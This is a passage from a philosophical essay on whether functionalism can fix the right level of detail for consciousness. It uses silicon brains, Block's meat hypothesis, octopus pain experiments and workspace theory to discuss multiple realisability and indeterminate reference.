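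A neuron does more than fire or stay silent. It responds to substances that spread through the surrounding tissue, including the gas nitric oxide, and to ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Its activity changes how it will respond in the future, and cells called astrocytes help to regulate its connections with other neurons. Because of how brains evolved, the same processes often both keep a cell alive and carry information. A replacement would have to do all of this at the right speed and in the same small space. Simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so even a very powerful chip might be unable to keep up.

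Cao makes no claim about consciousness, and her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle. Mogensen applies the same point to the principle in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Perhaps every system with our fine-grained organisation must have our experiences, but the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. The silicon brain in Chalmers's arguments would then be impossible to build.

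Cao's argument concerns the whole set of functions that a living brain performs. She is agnostic or even optimistic about whether other materials could support narrow abilities in restricted conditions, because far fewer details matter there, and she cites artificial networks that reproduce some human responses quite well. If consciousness consists in the brain's full, fine-grained organisation, perhaps only biological tissue can be conscious, but if it consists in a limited workspace, her argument does not rule out a conscious computer.

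### Is this still functionalism?

If only brains can play the role, functionalism may seem no different from the identity theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the most influential argument against identifying mental states with brain states was that mental states are multiply realisable. A functionalist who rejects this premise cannot use the argument.

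Cao replies that functionalists, behaviourists and identity theorists could all agree about which actual systems have minds, but for different reasons. Her functionalist thinks neurons matter because of what they do. If the laws of chemistry had been different and silicon could have done the same things, this functionalist would attribute the same mental states to it, but an identity theorist who thinks pain is a particular kind of neural activity would not.

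This answers the charge that the two theories are the same, but if the laws of nature prevent anything but neural tissue from playing the role, the theories still agree about every system that anyone could meet or build. A functionalist who describes the role this finely has to give up the idea that drew many people to functionalism, which was that Martians and machines could have minds.

A functional description can also be too fine to define a mental state. Cao quotes William Lycan, who thought it implausible that mental states are best identified with anything as specific as neuroanatomy, and she accepts that very fine-grained functionalism leads towards a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mind. Such a description would cause problems even among humans, because no two people have neurons that respond with identical timing, and nobody's brain does exactly the same thing twice. If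 the role of pain included the exact timing of every response and the movement of every ion, a man with toothache on Monday and Tuesday could not have been in pain on both days.

Functionalists therefore have a reason not to describe the functional role in the finest detail. The description has to be coarse enough to fit different people, and the same person on different occasions. But a description of neuron-level organisation that is loose enough to fit every healthy human brain meets this requirement, and so does a description of the limited workspace and broadcast.

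### Block's meat hypothesis

In "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025), Block defends the more radical possibility that consciousness requires biological mechanisms as well as computational roles. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, he separates the brain's computational processes, which fill certain causal roles, from the *subcomputational* biological mechanisms that realise them. Block thinks the many theories of consciousness that assume only the computational roles matter have neglected this possibility.

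His earlier work illustrates this possibility with two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid plays a causal role in the hydraulic computer, but we can't infer that the electronic one contains fluid. Similarly, experience might play a causal role in us, while something else played that role in a machine that felt nothing.

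Block's hypothesis and Cao's argument could lead to the same verdict on every computer, but they disagree about a machine that plays all the relevant roles without biological tissue:

| | Could something other than biological tissue play the role? | Would it then have the same mental state? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, in principle | Yes, by a law of nature |
| Cao | Perhaps not, at a fine grain | Yes |
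| Block's meat hypothesis | Yes, if the role is computational | Not necessarily |

Functionalists have to accept that a machine would be conscious if it played the functional role of consciousness, because they hold that a state's role makes it the mental state it is. Cao can accept this while doubting that such a machine is possible. On Block's hypothesis, a machine could play the role and still lack consciousness because the wrong kind of thing was playing it.

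Some functionalists will suspect that Block is only describing functional roles in finer detail. He has suggested that it might matter to consciousness that signals in the brain keep changing from electrical to chemical form and back. This alternation is useful because electrical signals are fast and chemical connections are easier for the brain to modify as it learns. If it matters to consciousness because of effects like these, it is part of a functional role, though perhaps not a computational one. Block anticipates this kind of dispute and replies that anyone who keeps moving to lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational. That answers a computational functionalist, but not a functionalist who includes non-computational causes and effects in the role. To reject that view as well, Block has to say that the biological mechanisms matter apart from anything they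 do.

Schwitzgebel raises a difficulty for fine-grained functionalists as well as for Block. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he imagines two systems that both learn flexibly, use language, describe themselves, cooperate and plan for the distant future. If one is conscious and the other isn't, consciousness makes no difference to any ability we would expect it to help with. He adds that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved from very different materials, and that it would be an odd coincidence if only creatures built like us were conscious. He doesn't think either point is decisive, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who makes consciousness depend on low-level biology. Functionalists who choose a very fine grain must likewise explain why a difference in ions or milliseconds should remove consciousness while leaving those abilities intact.

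## Octopuses and what could settle the grain

Octopuses are a real case of much the same problem that the fictional Commander Data raises. They have no neocortex, the layered part of the brain on which human consciousness seems to depend, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Yet they behave as if they can feel pain. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the injured spot until Crook gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injected with the acid and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic.

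Functionalists can't dismiss this behaviour just because octopuses are made differently from us. But they still have to say how much of our functional organisation a creature needs in order to feel anything.

### Putnam's octopus

Long before Crook's experiment, Hilary Putnam used octopuses to argue against the theory that mental states are physical and chemical states of the brain. His paper *The nature of mental states* first appeared in 1967. If pain is a physical-chemical state, every creature that feels pain, including an octopus, must be capable of being in that state. The theory also has to work for every other mental state. Putnam says it collapses if even one mental description, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus but has a different physical-chemical "correlate" in each.

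Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that this argument seems convincing only because it describes minds coarsely and brains finely. Humans and octopuses share the state of hunger if hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. Someone who took these differences into account would say that their mental states differ too. We can also describe brains coarsely or finely, which gives four combinations:

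| | Brains described coarsely | Brains described finely |
|---|---|---|
| **Minds described coarsely** | Same mental state, same brain state | Same mental state, different brain states |
| **Minds described finely** | Different mental states, same brain state | Different mental states, different brain states |

Putnam's argument works only if we describe minds coarsely and brains finely. If we describe both at the same grain, humans and octopuses share either both the mental state and the brain state or neither. In the longer version of their paper (1999), Bechtel and Mundale also criticise philosophers for ignoring the purposes for which scientists classify mental states and brain states.

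Neuroscientists do often describe brains coarsely. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He had studied 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded across species. More recently, researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, mainly by their connections, and expected the findings to apply to humans. Connections carry information from one area to another, so a map based on them already reflects what the areas do.

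This is good evidence that different mammals share brain states, but an octopus has no cortex, so Brodmann's numbered areas don't apply to it. To find a brain state that it shares with us, we would need a description such as "the activity that detects low energy reserves and makes the animal look for food", which specifies a functional role. A description of the brain that is coarse enough to cover both species therefore identifies the state by its role, as functionalists propose.

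It is also unclear what it means to describe a mind and a brain at the same grain. One city map is finer-grained than another if it shows every street on the other and more. We have no similar way to tell whether "hungry" is as coarse as "activity in this part of the brain". In an online discussion, *What is "the grain problem"?*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa questions whether "pain" and "octopus pain" are at different levels at all. The longer phrase may specify only whose pain it is, without adding detail about how the pain works.

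Bechtel and Mundale are still right that we can't say whether two species share a state until we decide how finely to describe it. They think the right grain depends on why we are making the comparison. That is sensible for hunger, which a fisherman and a nutritionist may want to classify differently, but whether an injured octopus feels anything shouldn't depend on why somebody is asking.

### How much of a workspace is enough?

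Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, points out that most scientific theories of consciousness are hard to apply to other creatures, which are unlikely to have exactly our architecture. The *specificity problem* is the problem of determining how much of the human architecture a creature needs to be conscious.

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) shows how this affects workspace theory. On a cautious reading, the theory is only about healthy adults who can report their experiences, so it doesn't apply to octopuses. On an ambitious reading, entry into any global workspace makes information conscious, but then we have to decide what counts as a global workspace. The human one sends information to many *consumer systems*, including those for speech, planning, decision-making and understanding other minds. Birch asks how many of these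 we could disconnect before the person stopped being conscious. We have no reason to insist on all of them, but if we accept any kind of broadcast to any kind of system, very simple robots will count as conscious.

Suppose biologists found a hub in the octopus brain. Information from the eyes, skin and memory competes to enter it, and the hub passes on one item at a time to the systems that choose a route, select prey and learn from mistakes. This octopus has no language and no idea what other animals are thinking. Here are four versions of workspace theory, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

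| What consciousness requires | Healthy human adult | Octopus with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Information reaches many processes | Yes | Yes |
| It also has to compete for a limited channel | Yes | Yes |
| The channel also serves speech and thoughts about other minds | Yes | No |
| The parts also affect one another as human neurons do | Yes | No |

Healthy adults meet all four requirements, so studying them won't show where to stop.

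If the hub serves every process in the octopus's central brain but few of those in the arms, it misses most of the animal's neurons. Theorists could disagree about whether this broadcast is global, since it covers the brain but not the whole nervous system. Humans also have a large network of neurons in the gut that the broadcast doesn't reach, but workspace theorists have never needed to decide whether that matters.

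Studying patients can answer part of the question. Someone who can't speak after a stroke may still nod or write, which is good evidence that consciousness doesn't require speech. But this method works only while the patient can report the experience in some way. To find out which other consumer systems are dispensable, Birch says, we would first need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious.

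Birch calls the general problem the *dilemma of demandingness*. We have good evidence that a healthy human brain with its entire workspace is enough for consciousness, but no other animal has one. A less demanding condition would apply to more animals, but the evidence from humans supports it less strongly. If everyone with features A, B and C is conscious, we can reasonably conclude that the three together are enough, but not that A alone is.

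The neuroscientist Björn Merker accepts a much less demanding condition. He thinks certain structures in the midbrain, beneath the cortex, are enough for consciousness. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended this theory to insects, whose brains have a structure that seems to do a similar job. To find evidence of consciousness in people without a working cortex, Merker studied children born with most of their cortex missing, interviewing many of their carers and analysing thousands of the carers' emails. The children seemed to recognise people and respond to them emotionally, but they had varying amounts of cortex left and couldn't report their experiences. Merker's theory is more informative about insects than workspace theory, but the evidence for it from humans is much weaker.

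### Giving each version a probability

One proposal is to give each version of a theory a probability instead of looking for the right one. Suppose a theorist is sure that one of the four versions in the table is correct, and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, from the least demanding to the most. The octopus satisfies the two least demanding versions, so the probability that it is conscious is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The probability for the noticeboard robot, which broadcasts without any competition, is only 0.2. If the theorist instead thinks there is a 50% chance that some version of workspace theory is true, these versions contribute 0.3 to the octopus's total, and rival theories may add more.

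This is a reasonable way to make decisions while the science is unsettled, and it avoids pretending that we know the right grain. The difficulty is where the probabilities come from. Bayes's theorem tells us how data D should change the odds between two versions of a theory, V₁ and V₂:

P(V₁ | D) / P(V₂ | D) = [P(D | V₁) / P(D | V₂)] × [P(V₁) / P(V₂)]

If both versions predict the human data equally well, the ratio in the first pair of square brackets is 1, and the data don't change the odds.

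Other data can change these probabilities. If a patient lacked one of the features in the table but described her experiences normally, the theorist should lower the probability of any version that requires that feature. But evidence from such patients won't settle how much of our organisation an animal that can't describe anything needs to be conscious.

The proposal also relies on the distinction between a correlate and a constitutive basis. If workspace theory is right, the theorist's 0.6 is the probability that the features the octopus lacks only accompany consciousness in humans.

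### Which details explain the abilities?

Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, suggests a way to find the right level of detail. The argument assumes that introspection isn't wildly unreliable, and that the division between conscious and unconscious things is a real one. It has to be more like the division between living and non-living things than the one between what is trendy and what isn't. The argument then has five steps:

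1. We don't need to suppose that other creatures have experiences in order to explain most of their behaviour. An intelligent being with no experiences could explain it by describing how their brains process information. We believe that others have experiences because we have them ourselves, and we extend this to creatures that seem to be in similar states.
2. To draw a conclusion about one case from another, we need some mechanism that makes them alike. If one chilli is hot, we can expect the others on the bush to be hot because they grew on the same plant in the same conditions.
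3. In humans, conscious perception seems to help with a whole group of abilities, including overriding a habitual response, quickly learning that a rule has reversed and combining information from different senses. When experimenters mask a stimulus so that people don't notice it, people lose these abilities with respect to it. A good explanation is that all of the abilities depend on one kind of processing.
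4. If an octopus has the same abilities, this is evidence of consciousness only insofar as it is evidence of the same kind of processing.
5. If we discover that a very different mechanism produces the octopus's abilities, its behaviour stops being evidence that it is conscious. This wouldn't show that the octopus is unconscious, just as learning that a fuel gauge is stuck on empty wouldn't show that there is fuel in the tank.

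Mechanisms made of different materials can be similar. Mckilliam compares three mousetraps. In a spring trap, a trigger detects the mouse and a bar catches it. In another trap, a beer can covered in peanut butter sits balanced over a bucket and spins when a mouse climbs onto it, dropping the mouse in. Both traps have a part that detects mice and a part that holds them, so the same simple model describes both. A glue trap holds mice but arguably has nothing that detects them, so the model doesn't fit it. Similarly, a model of the human workspace fits an octopus only if the model's parts correspond, at least roughly, to parts or activities of the octopus's brain.

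We still have to decide how detailed the model should be. Mckilliam proposes choosing the model that best explains why the abilities come and go together. If that is a model of how information flows, details about neurons may not matter to consciousness. If adding those details improves the explanation, they probably do. Mckilliam says at the start that the relevant mechanisms are cognitive ones, which psychologists describe in terms of information, but ends by calling this an open question that research can resolve.

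Biologists could test this by masking a stimulus and seeing whether octopuses lose all these abilities together. If octopuses could still learn that a rule had reversed but could no longer combine sight with touch, a single process like ours probably wouldn't be responsible for both.

Not every functionalist will accept the fourth step, though. If consciousness consists in having these abilities, an octopus with the abilities is conscious whatever mechanism produces them. Mckilliam replies that we can coherently imagine a creature with all the abilities and no experiences. This is a problem for people who think that functionalism follows from the meaning of "conscious". Those who treat it as a scientific hypothesis can agree that we can imagine such a creature but deny that one is possible. Mckilliam doubts that they could support the hypothesis without already assuming it.

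A more serious problem is that the best model depends on which abilities it has to explain. A simple model of a workspace might explain the three abilities above. If we add the ability to describe an experience, the best model will probably have to include language, and it won't fit the octopus. Mckilliam accepts that more detailed models may explain more of the abilities. To leave speech off the list, we would need a reason to think that it merely accompanies consciousness in humans, which is the kind of thing we were meant to learn from the method.

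### Can evidence decide?

Michel is much less hopeful in *Fish and Microchips*. Some researchers argue that fish can't feel pain because they have no neocortex. Michel asks how far we should take the usual reply, that pain may have a different realiser in fish. In the nineteenth century, physiologists argued over decapitated frogs. When an experimenter put acid on such a frog's thigh, it tried to wipe the acid away with the foot on that side. If the experimenter had amputated that foot, the frog seemed to hesitate and then tried the other one. If pain can have a different realiser in fish, perhaps it can also have one in a frog without a brain.

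To rule out pain in the headless frog, we would need a necessary condition for pain, such as having a brain. Michel argues that we could test this condition only by checking whether every creature that feels pain has a brain. But we would then need to know already whether the headless frog feels pain, which is the question we wanted to use the condition to answer. The same circularity prevents us from showing that pain has different realisers in humans and fish.

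According to Michel, the root of the problem is that nobody has defined pain by its function. A corkscrew is defined as something that removes corks, so we can easily tell that two very different objects are both corkscrews. If we had a similar definition of pain, we could check whether fish fit it.

Michel's problem remains even if functionalism is true, because functionalism implies only that pain has some functional role, not how finely to describe it. The octopus with the hub satisfies only some of the four versions of workspace theory, but like the bottleneck robot, it can't help us choose between them unless we already know whether it is conscious.

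But Michel is too quick to conclude that evidence can't help. Scientists can also judge a claim by how much it explains, without always testing it directly. For example, competition for a limited channel might explain why people who concentrate on one thing often fail to notice another. Broadcast alone wouldn't explain this, so we would have some reason to prefer the limited workspace. As with Commander Data, though, explanations help less in choosing between the limited workspace and the neuron-level organisation that realises it in humans.

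### What if there is no right grain?

So far, the difficulty has been to discover the right grain. Birch's paper on the moral status of animals considers the possibility that there isn't one. The argument, which comes from the philosopher David Papineau, is about *a posteriori materialism*. On this view, consciousness is a physical property, but we can't discover this just by thinking about the concept, much as nobody could learn that water is H₂O just by thinking about the word "water". The argument goes like this:

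1. For an a posteriori materialist, the concept of consciousness isn't the concept of a functional role, and many of our beliefs about consciousness, such as that science could never explain it, are false. Neither a definition nor our beliefs can therefore single out the property that the concept refers to.
2. The concept must instead refer to whatever property our use of it tracks. We apply it to some of our own states and not to others. For example, we are conscious of a blue sky but not of digesting our breakfast.
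3. In humans, the states we apply it to all share a functional property, F, such as being in the global workspace. They also share the neuronal property, N, that realises F in humans.
4. Nothing about the concept, or about how we use it, favours F over N. We can't leave the choice to experts, as we can with a word like "arthritis", because textbooks on consciousness refer us back to our own experiences.
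5. Therefore there is no fact about whether the concept refers to F or to N.

N probably depends on the neocortex, which would restrict it to mammals, whereas birds, fish and octopuses may well have F. An octopus with F but not N would be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. This indeterminacy would be much more disruptive than ordinary vagueness, because it could apply to most of the animal kingdom rather than a few borderline species. It also differs from Block's harder problem, which assumes there is a fact about whether such creatures are conscious, even if we can't discover it.

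The philosopher Peter Carruthers illustrates a similar argument with a woman who calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". Where she lives, these neighbourhoods are all wealthy and have few guns. In another country, some wealthy neighbourhoods might have many guns, and it would be unclear whether her phrase applied to them. Nicholas Shea suggests looking at the inferences she makes. If she correctly predicts that someone will soon clear up the litter in "that sort of neighbourhood", she is probably right because the residents are wealthy, not because they have few guns. Her phrase is then more likely to refer to wealth.

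Birch doubts that this helps us choose between F and N. We can correctly predict that people will remember things they consciously saw. F explains this through the connection between the workspace and memory, and N explains it through the neurons that realise both. The two explanations don't compete.

How much of this argument applies to functionalists depends on why they are functionalists. Those who think that "conscious" means having states with a certain role reject the first step. Functionalists who rely on scientific evidence may accept it, but they can't accept the conclusion as it stands. Functionalism implies that "consciousness" refers to something functional, so it wouldn't be definitely true if there were no fact about whether the term referred to F or to N.

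But there may still be no fact about *which* functional property it refers to. In Carruthers's version of the argument, both candidates are functional properties. One is having some kind of global workspace, and the other is having one with the specific architecture of the human workspace. Birch thinks Shea's suggestion may be more useful here, because one of these properties may have just enough detail to explain our abilities and no more. That could give us a reason to choose between broadcast and the limited workspace. But neuron-level organisation, which realises the workspace in humans, is a functional property too. If Birch is right that F and N explain our successful predictions equally well, then the limited workspace and neuron-level organisation seem to explain them equally well too.

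A functionalist could reply that the limited workspace gives the better explanation because it leaves out unnecessary detail. This is often a good reason to prefer an explanation, but it's less clear that it can settle what a word refers to.

If it can't, the distinction between a correlate and a constitutive basis ends in a different way from the one the collapse claim describes. The collapse claim assumes that there is a right level of description. If the reference of "consciousness" is indeterminate, there is no single basis for a correlate to match. Suppose the only two candidates are the limited workspace and neuron-level organisation:

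| System | Limited workspace | Neuron-level organisation | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, awake | Yes | Yes | Definitely |
| Octopus with the hub | Yes | No | No fact either way |
| Burglar alarm | No | No | Definitely not |

If the collapse claim is right, there is a true answer about whether an octopus is conscious, even if nobody ever finds it, but if the reference of "consciousness" is indeterminate, there is no such answer. Even then, the distinction between a correlate and a constitutive basis wouldn't disappear completely, because some properties aren't candidates for the reference. For example, the electrical response that vanishes when people don't have to report what they see would still be only a correlate.

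Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, defends a related view. If consciousness is a complex physical or functional property, it probably belongs to a family of similar properties that are about equally important. The question whether a lobster is conscious might then have an answer, but learning it wouldn't tell us anything significant about the lobster if we already knew how its body and brain worked. Derek Parfit held a similar view about personal identity but found it incredible in the case of consciousness. He didn't think it could be an empty question whether a creature was unconscious or in great pain.

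Most people will sympathise with Parfit when they think about an injured octopus. Lee responds that no complex material property could create a division as deep as the one Parfit has in mind. Functionalists should take this seriously, because two descriptions of the same role at slightly different grains may differ only in a minor detail. It would be surprising if that detail determined whether a creature is in agony or feels nothing.

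If there is no fact about whether octopuses are conscious, we could decide to count only creatures with brains like ours. Birch imagines a species of bird that evolves human-level intelligence and forms its own concept of consciousness by reflecting on its own states. These birds could decide, for the same reason, to count only creatures with brains like theirs, and they would then treat humans as unconscious.
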